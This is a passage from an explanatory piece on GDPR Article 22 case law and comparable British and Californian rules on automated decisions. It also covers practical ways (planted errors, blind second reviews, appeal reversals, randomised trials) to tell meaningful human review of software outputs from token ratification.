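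The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment, treated Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle. Organisations can therefore breach it even if nobody objects, although the article's use of the word "right" suggests that people have to claim the protection.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's interests. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as something a law might authorise. A parliament could therefore allow the benefits office to suspend payments automatically, though decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions.

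Even when an exception allows an automated decision, the affected person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for someone at the organisation to intervene. Article 22 expressly grants these rights where the exception is based on a contract or consent, and the Court held that a law authorising automated decisions must grant them too.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Baum and Laux note that many readers take it to require a human in the loop. By that standard, any organisation could avoid Article 22 by hiring someone to approve each decision with a single click.

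### More than a token gesture

The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The working party brought together the EU's national data protection authorities, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed the guidelines.

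Oversight counts only if it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) repeats in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. When the organisation assesses the risks of its data processing, it should also record how far people are involved and at what stage.

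Under data protection guidelines, a decision based on a system's recommendation is not solely automated if the reviewer takes other factors into account. A caseworker who reads a letter about a flooded flat before deciding is clearly involved in this sense, but she probably is not if she confirms flags from a summary screen, however many she confirms. The guidelines do not bind courts, but judges have drawn on them.

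### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells banks and other businesses how creditworthy people are. It compares a person with others who have similar characteristics to calculate a score that predicts, for example, whether she will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete data she believed was wrong.

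SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights because it regarded them as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected a loan applicant's complaint about SCHUFA, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court saw a gap in the law. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, SCHUFA would not owe her the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Wiesbaden judges asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

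In December 2023 the Court answered that it is. It reached this result by checking the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation about someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.
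3. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the score itself significantly affected OQ.

The Court added that on a narrower reading, companies could get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them and calling the score mere preparation. It did not decide whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. The Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German law authorised the scoring, and seriously doubted that it did, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores but not their calculation.

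### What happens to the signature

Advocate General Priit Pikamäe, the Court's adviser in the case, had recommended the same result. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) explains that Pikamäe considered a lender's own decision "purely formal" if the score had in effect settled it beforehand. The score would then be an automated decision even if the lender proved that a loan officer had signed every refusal, and no one would need to find out what the officer was thinking. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave.

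Judging human involvement by outcomes can make even careful review look like a token check. A caseworker who searches every file and rejects only the flags that a document contradicts might still confirm 96% of them. A judge who saw only that figure might conclude that a flag leads to a suspension in almost all cases. The flag would then count as an automated decision even though the caseworker had reviewed every claim properly. The consequences would be manageable, since the office would need a law authorising the flags and claimants would gain the right to contest them.

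The benefits office could reply that SCHUFA concerned three parties. The Court worried that the scoring company and the lender could each refer people to the other. The benefits office both runs the system and makes the decision, so a claimant knows whom to ask. The judgment leaves room for this argument, but the Court also relied on the general aim of protecting people from the risks of automated processing, and those risks do not depend on how many organisations are involved.

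An earlier Dutch case concerned SyRI, a system the government used to identify people worth investigating for benefit fraud and similar offences. According to Biber, the District Court of The Hague accepted in 2020 that a SyRI risk report significantly affects a person's private life. The court left open whether Article 22 applied, but found that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life because it revealed too little about how the system worked.

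### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

The SCHUFA judges looked at the score's influence on lenders, while the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked at the human reviewers in a case about Uber. Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that software applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious behaviour, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider other facts besides the software's information, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

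A lower court had accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers had not effectively disputed it (rulings discussed in van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). But in April 2023 the appeal court found that Uber had breached Article 22 in the case of three drivers, because the company had not explained how the employees influenced the decisions. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side.

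The team worked from an office in Kraków. The court was not convinced that the team's role amounted to "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which supported the drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a first block and based its decision on that conversation.

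The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, which nobody disputed, and the court considered this enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview gives a reviewer information that the software lacks, as the insurer's letter does in the flooded man's file, but it doesn't prove that the involvement was real, since the interviewer may have already made up his mind.

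Uber lost because it could not show that the employees in Kraków had done enough, and the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. The court did not establish what the employees had done. This burden of proof helps affected people a great deal, because the three drivers only had to challenge Uber's account of its own procedure and did not have to prove that an employee in another country had suffered from automation bias. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

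### Suspended first, reviewed later

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a complaint that a French human rights association made in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no human was involved when Uber temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, or when it blocked or removed drivers with low customer ratings. It also found that Uber had failed to inform drivers properly, which PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) describes as a separate breach.

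Uber disagreed and said it would appeal, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also said the fine was disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021.

The part of the decision that matters most to other organisations concerns the temporary blocks. A driver loses income as soon as the software blocks his account, whatever a reviewer decides later. If the authority's view is upheld on appeal, an office whose software stops payments before a caseworker reviews the case would be making an automated decision on the day the payments stop, and would need one of the exceptions in Article 22.

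Some automated decisions are too numerous for anyone to review individually. The Amsterdam court held in 2023 that Uber's pricing affects drivers considerably because it applies to every trip and determines their income. A foundation connected with Worker Info Exchange has since brought a collective claim arguing that automated pay and trip allocation both breach Article 22, as described on Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

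In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill from the Omnibus on AI. The amendment would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would widen the contract exception but would not change what counts as human involvement.

### Definitions in Britain and California

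The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the British version. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by means of profiling. Fraud scoring is a form of profiling, so the more a suspension depends on the score, the harder it is to call the caseworker's involvement meaningful.

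The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, though it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases count. It also relaxes the old prohibition, so an organisation may usually automate a significant decision that does not use sensitive data, provided it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

California is more specific. Its privacy regulator finished rules on automated decision-making in 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if she:

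- knows how to interpret and use the system's output;
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

An earlier draft of California's rules would also have covered technology that played a key part in a person's decision. The regulator dropped this, so a California lender can rely heavily on a score without falling under the rules, as long as its loan officers meet all three conditions. SCHUFA could lead to the opposite result for the same lender, because the Court considered how much influence the score had. Under California's rules, the careful caseworker with her 96% would count as involved.

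### Power, information and consideration

These sources broadly agree that a reviewer must be able to change the result, have the information and competence to judge it, and actually consider the case.

The reviewer must be able to change the result, which rules out compelling her to accept it, for example by giving her a screen with no "reject" button. It is less clear whether the requirement is met when the button works but the manager punishes people for using it. The European guidelines and California's rules both refer to authority, in the sense of formal power, and neither expressly addresses the consequences for a reviewer who overrides the system. According to former employees, naviHealth's case managers could depart from the software's prediction but risked their jobs if they did. A claimant could argue that someone who risks dismissal for changing a decision does not really have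 the authority to change it. That argument seems right, but a court would have to interpret the texts broadly to accept it.

The SCHUFA approach would catch some of this coercion indirectly. If a limit on rejections makes staff confirm nearly every flag, the outcomes will show that the flag determines the decision. But the outcomes would look the same if staff believed the score, so they can't be used to distinguish coercion from trust.

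A caseworker who never opens the file fails the requirement to consider the case, whether she is tired or defers to the system. Data protection law is stricter here than Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, which mainly protect a reviewer's ability to refuse. Under the GDPR, an office whose caseworkers are free to reject flags but never look at them is still making solely automated decisions. The law also places the consequences on the office, which is reasonable because the office sets the workload.

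### Contesting is different from refusing

The caseworker can reject a flag before it takes effect, and the man's payment then continues. The man cannot do this, and once the office suspends his payment, he can only ask somebody to review the decision. He goes without the money in the meantime unless the office restores it. But he knows where the deposit came from, and he has a much stronger reason than she does to make sure somebody reads the letter.

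The reviewer's refusal and the claimant's challenge can therefore each correct errors that the other misses. In Washington, a victim's father, not the staff, discovered the wrong release dates. But only a reviewer can help the many people who never challenge a decision because they are ill, don't know that software was involved or assume that the office must be right.

To contest a decision, a person has to understand it. The Dutch commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that the court in the Uber cases required information about the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons. The Court of Justice confirmed a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that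 she was entitled to a comprehensible account of how the check had used her data. A formula would not be enough, but telling her which changes in her data would have altered the result might help. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

Under European guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office quotes, whoever hears the challenge must meet the same standard as the original reviewer and should also consider anything the affected person has added. If the flooded man's complaint goes back to a caseworker who is still subject to the limit on rejections, the caseworker may simply confirm the decision again.

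The main weakness of these rights is that they apply only when no human was meaningfully involved. Metikoš criticises the Amsterdam court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, whereas Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. The driver Uber interviewed lost both his Article 22 claim and his claim to information. The British safeguards and California's rules have the same limit. So if the caseworker considers the man's letter but misunderstands it, Article 22 gives him no right to contest her decision. He may have an ordinary benefits appeal, but someone refused a loan by a bank may have no comparable appeal.

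The AI Act partly fills this gap. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, even when a person made the final choice, but it does not entitle them to a new decision. Ji argues that research on human oversight similarly concentrates on the professional using the system and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. The law also gives organisations a motive to exaggerate their reviewers' role, because an office that can present its caseworkers as the real decision-makers does not have to hear claimants under Article 22 of the GDPR.

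## How to tell review from ratification

An office that says its caseworkers make the decisions will usually offer its log as proof. A log can show how many outputs each reviewer handled, how many they overrode and how long they spent on each. Such figures are public for a few organisations. They are easy to misread because careful and careless reviewers can have almost the same figures.

### Polish counsellors and the 0.58%

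From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. About a third were placed in a group for which most offices had nothing to offer. Counsellors could change the result, but did so in 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska). Nearly half of the counsellors had changed a result at least once, so many of them knew how to do it.

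Counsellors had to type a justification for each change, and a green warning on the screen reminded them that the system recorded it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that staff mostly lacked the time to consider results in detail, and that they feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. In a government evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so respect for the score probably doesn't explain the low rate of changes, at least in those offices.

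The rate also leaves out some of the judgment that counsellors exercised. They filled in 16 of the 24 answers behind each score during an interview, choosing from lists that the unemployed person could not see. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people who lacked only an address, and poor job-seeking skills for those with poor hygiene. These choices affected the score, but the software did not count them as overrides. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. That is the length of the conversation, so it does not show how long counsellors considered a result before accepting it.

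According to Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r., sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), Poland's labour minister argued before the Constitutional Tribunal that profiling did not limit anyone's rights. People could not appeal against their group, but they could ask the job centre to profile them again at any time. The Tribunal accepted the lack of a separate appeal but struck down the provision that let the minister set the method by regulation. The government decided to scrap the scheme by December 2019.

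### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on a claim with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for that diagnosis. Company doctors then signed the denials of mismatched claims in batches. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed internal documents showing that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which at the average speed amounts to about 40 hours of work.

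Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody went without care. It also denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, but repeatedly declined to elaborate. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) mentions a California lawsuit with claims against Cigna similar to those against UnitedHealth.

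An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence of ratification, because nobody can open and read a medical file that fast. Longer times are much weaker evidence of review, since a reviewer may spend five minutes looking only for reasons to agree, or leave the file open without reading it. The Cigna figures count only denials, so they can't be used to calculate an override rate.

### Overrides that cannot happen

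An override rate of zero may mean that reviewers cannot override. In Australia, assessors interview older people who need care at home, and an algorithm uses the results to classify their needs. Assessors have been unable to override the classification since 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) wrote in internal notes that officials decide each classification but must follow the method in the rules. According to HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026), the minister responsible told parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input".

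After months of criticism, the department let assessors reopen and amend an assessment instead of restoring the override. Experts called this a workaround, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Assessors can now change the algorithm's inputs but not override its output. Like the Polish counsellors, they may exercise judgment that an override rate would not measure.

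### Two offices with the same override rate

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and two offices each override 30. Reviewers in Office A read the files. They correct 28 errors and spoil 2 outputs that were right. Reviewers in Office B override at random. Because only one output in twenty is wrong, they correct 1.5 errors on average and spoil 28.5 correct outputs. (Each decision here has only two possible answers, so overriding a wrong output always makes it right.)

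| | Office A | Office B | No reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs overridden | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Errors corrected | 28 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 2 | 28.5 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions left | 24 | 77 | 50 |
| Share of errors caught | 56% | 3% | 0% |
| Share of correct outputs spoiled | 0.2% | 3% | 0% |

Both offices report an override rate of 3%, but Office B would make fewer mistakes if it sent its reviewers home.

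The last two rows of the table measure how well reviewers tell wrong outputs from right ones, which the override rate does not. The share of errors caught is the proportion of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and the share of correct outputs spoiled is the proportion of right outputs that they change. An office needs both figures, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error but spoil every correct output. Gaube and colleagues likewise judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and count the mistakes that reviewers introduce as a separate risk.

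Reviewers improve the office's decisions only if they correct more errors than they create. With 950 correct outputs and 50 wrong ones, they must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. If the system improves until only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the figure rises to 99. This calculation again treats all mistakes as equally bad.

Override rates become even less informative when a system is nearly free of error. If it gets 998 of 1,000 outputs right, someone who checks every file perfectly will override two, and someone who opens no files will override none. The former paediatrician who developed PXDX said that it allowed Cigna to identify claims it had a right to deny. If he was right, doctors who read every file would also have denied almost every claim. The Polish override rate of 0.58% would also be about right if the score was wrong in one case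 in 170. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective, which makes so few errors hard to believe, but the override rate alone would not have given a reason to doubt it.

An office therefore needs to know whether its reviewers would have refused a wrong output if they had received one.

### Planting errors

The most direct way to tell review from ratification is to give reviewers wrong outputs on purpose. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers check whether they notice its errors and override them accurately. The benefits office could take closed claims whose correct outcome it knows, such as the flooded man's, add a false flag to each and slip them into the caseworkers' queues. It would have to make sure that confirming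 a false flag didn't stop anyone's payments.

Ten planted flags are enough to expose someone who never checks, because a caseworker who catches half of all errors has about a one in a thousand chance of missing all ten. Measuring how well a careful caseworker performs takes more cases. If she catches 28 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the system's real mistakes. A flag with the wrong claimant's name tests only whether the reviewer looks at the screen. Planted errors should also be rare, because reviewers who keep finding errors are likely to become more watchful. Staff should know that the office runs such tests, but not which cases are false. Knowing this may make them more careful, so the office cannot assume that they will catch as many errors once testing stops.

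Faults in a tool used by the Dutch probation services created a similar test by accident. Staff use the tool, OxRec, to estimate the risk of reoffending when they advise courts and prosecutors about suspects and offenders. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV) found in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* that the software had been making incorrect predictions since its introduction in 2018. Using simulations, it estimated that about 21% of cases would have fallen into a different risk category, usually a higher one, if the tool had worked as intended. The government's answers to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, give 6% for violent reoffending. Staff used the tool about 44,000 times a year, according to Security Management, and the faults went unnoticed for years.

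Training material told staff that the tool only supported their judgment, but in some situations the services encouraged them to adopt its result. An internal podcast claimed that without the tool, their judgment was no better than tossing a coin. The inspectorate did not examine how much the scores affected the final advice, so staff may have made up for some of the errors with what they knew about each person.

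They could hardly have found the fault itself, because one person in a category slightly too low looks much like anyone else. The mistake became visible only when somebody compared the software with the tool's intended method. Planted errors test whether reviewers notice mistakes they could recognise from a file, so an office also needs someone to check the software. The inspectorate informed the probation services' directors in July 2025 and they began making improvements, but the tool remained in use until 12 February 2026. The government told parliament that the services could not responsibly have paused it sooner.

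### Blind second reviews

Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistake the testers thought of. To look for others, the office can draw a random sample of finished claims and have a second person decide each one from the file, without seeing the score or the first decision. If the first caseworker agreed with the system on 99 claims out of 100, but blind reviewers agree with it on only 88 of the same claims, the score is probably influencing her.

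This does not prove that she decided wrongly, because the system may be better than either of them, as it was when it got 90% of claims right and the caseworker 80%. Somebody else therefore has to determine the right answer on the 12 claims where the system and the blind reviewers disagree, preferably with evidence that has emerged since. The office can then estimate how many of the system's errors she caught.

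The sample has to include outputs that caseworkers confirmed, because an error that everybody let through won't be among the overridden ones. Even then, the method misses errors that people and the system share. If the blind reviewers also count every large deposit as income, they will agree with the flag on the flooded man's claim.

### Reversals on appeal

Appeals give an office a second opinion on some of its decisions without a special study. In the United States, many insurers must now publish how often they approve a treatment after first refusing it. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the 2025 figures for the largest insurers. These insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal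 insurance marketplace. The figures include all appealed refusals, whether or not software played a part.

A high reversal rate can mean that the first reviewer did not look properly, but it can also mean that the doctor's original request lacked a document. Few people appeal, and those who do may have the strongest cases. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal against a PXDX denial. If 50 of 1,000 people who are denied appeal and 25 win, the reversal rate is 50%, but anywhere from 25 to 975 of the denials could be wrong. The American rules do not require insurers to publish how many appeals they received.

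A low rate of reversals on appeal is not reassuring either if the same organisation hears the appeals. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor reversed it seven months after the test. Reversals by independent reviewers are better evidence, and an office should count them separately. Appeals also reveal only mistakes against the claimant, since people have no reason to appeal against payments they should not have received.

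### Changing the cost of refusal

These methods can show that a caseworker misses errors, but not whether she accepts the score because she trusts it or because she fears losing her contract. To separate authority from coercion, the office can make refusing less risky and see whether caseworkers refuse more often.

The office could lift the limit on rejections for a randomly chosen half of its teams for three months, while planting the same errors in everyone's queue. If the teams under the limit caught 10 of 50 planted errors and the others caught 35, that would show the limit was stopping caseworkers from acting on judgments they were able to make. The office could test the rejection form, or the logging of overrides by name, in the same way.

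If both groups catch 10, the limit is probably not the main obstacle. The caseworkers may be deferring to the system or not paying attention, and changing how hard it is to refuse cannot show which. Giving them more time for each file might, since it should mainly help people who were rushed.

Caseworkers can also override more often without judging better. If rejecting a flag becomes easier than confirming it, tired caseworkers may start rejecting flags at random, as in Office B. The trial therefore has to measure the errors caseworkers catch and the correct outputs they override, as well as total overrides.

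Polish job centres would have suited such an experiment, because the typed justification, the on-screen warning and the fear of supervisors all made it harder to change a result. Staff said they complied because of these obstacles and a lack of time. They were probably right, but people can be mistaken about their reasons.

Several things could confound the test. Dropping a long form saves time as well as trouble, so caseworkers might catch more errors only because they can read more files. The office could correct for this by giving the other teams a lighter workload. Staff who hear that rejections no longer count against them may also conclude that their managers have lost faith in the system, and it would then lose authority at the same time as refusing it became easier.

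Logging is especially hard to interpret, because a record can make people afraid to dissent but can also make them more careful, as accountability did in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues. If the office stops logging overrides, it may remove both a threat and a reason to check.

Caseworkers may also stay afraid after the limit is lifted. They may not believe it has gone, and colleagues who used to reject many flags may already have lost their contracts. A trial that finds no change after a month is therefore weak evidence that staff were free to reject flags all along. Comparing the same teams before and after gives even weaker evidence, because the claims, the software or the manager may also have changed.

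### Checklists and measured performance

Regulators will have to judge many offices and cannot run a long experiment in each. Langer, Lazar and Baum expect tests of compliance with the AI Act's oversight rules to fall somewhere between checklists and measured performance. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether the overseer has had training, has been told about automation bias and has a stop button. This is quick, but an office can tick every box and still have ineffective oversight. Measuring performance gives evidence of whether oversight works, but it takes money and expertise. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear how often to repeat the tests as software and staff change.

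Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and adding empirical tests where its results are unclear. It may be better to test the offices that pass as well. A failed item can be conclusive, since caseworkers without a "reject" button cannot refuse. Passing every item is much weaker evidence of real review, because a caseworker who confirms forty flags in ten minutes may still have a training certificate and a working button.

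A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes between the control an organisation's policy promises, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism worked. A checklist that covers only policies and training will miss the manager's limit on rejections. Auditors could easily add questions about how many cases reviewers must clear in a day and what happens to those who disagree.

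Basic performance tests need not take a large office much time. Ten planted flags at five minutes each take a caseworker 50 minutes, and a blind review of 100 files takes a colleague a little over eight hours. But a small lender that refuses forty applications a month may have too few cases to learn much. It might have to rely on tests that the system's provider runs with reviewers at several firms, even though their working conditions may differ from its own.

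Some decisions also have no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. An employer can still plant a factual mistake, such as a summary that omits an applicant's qualification, and see whether the recruiter notices. That tests whether she reads applications, but not whether her choices are fair.

Langer and colleagues also warn that an organisation could justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible. An office can guard against this by deciding, before it sees the results, what share of errors its reviewers must catch and what share of correct outputs they may wrongly change.
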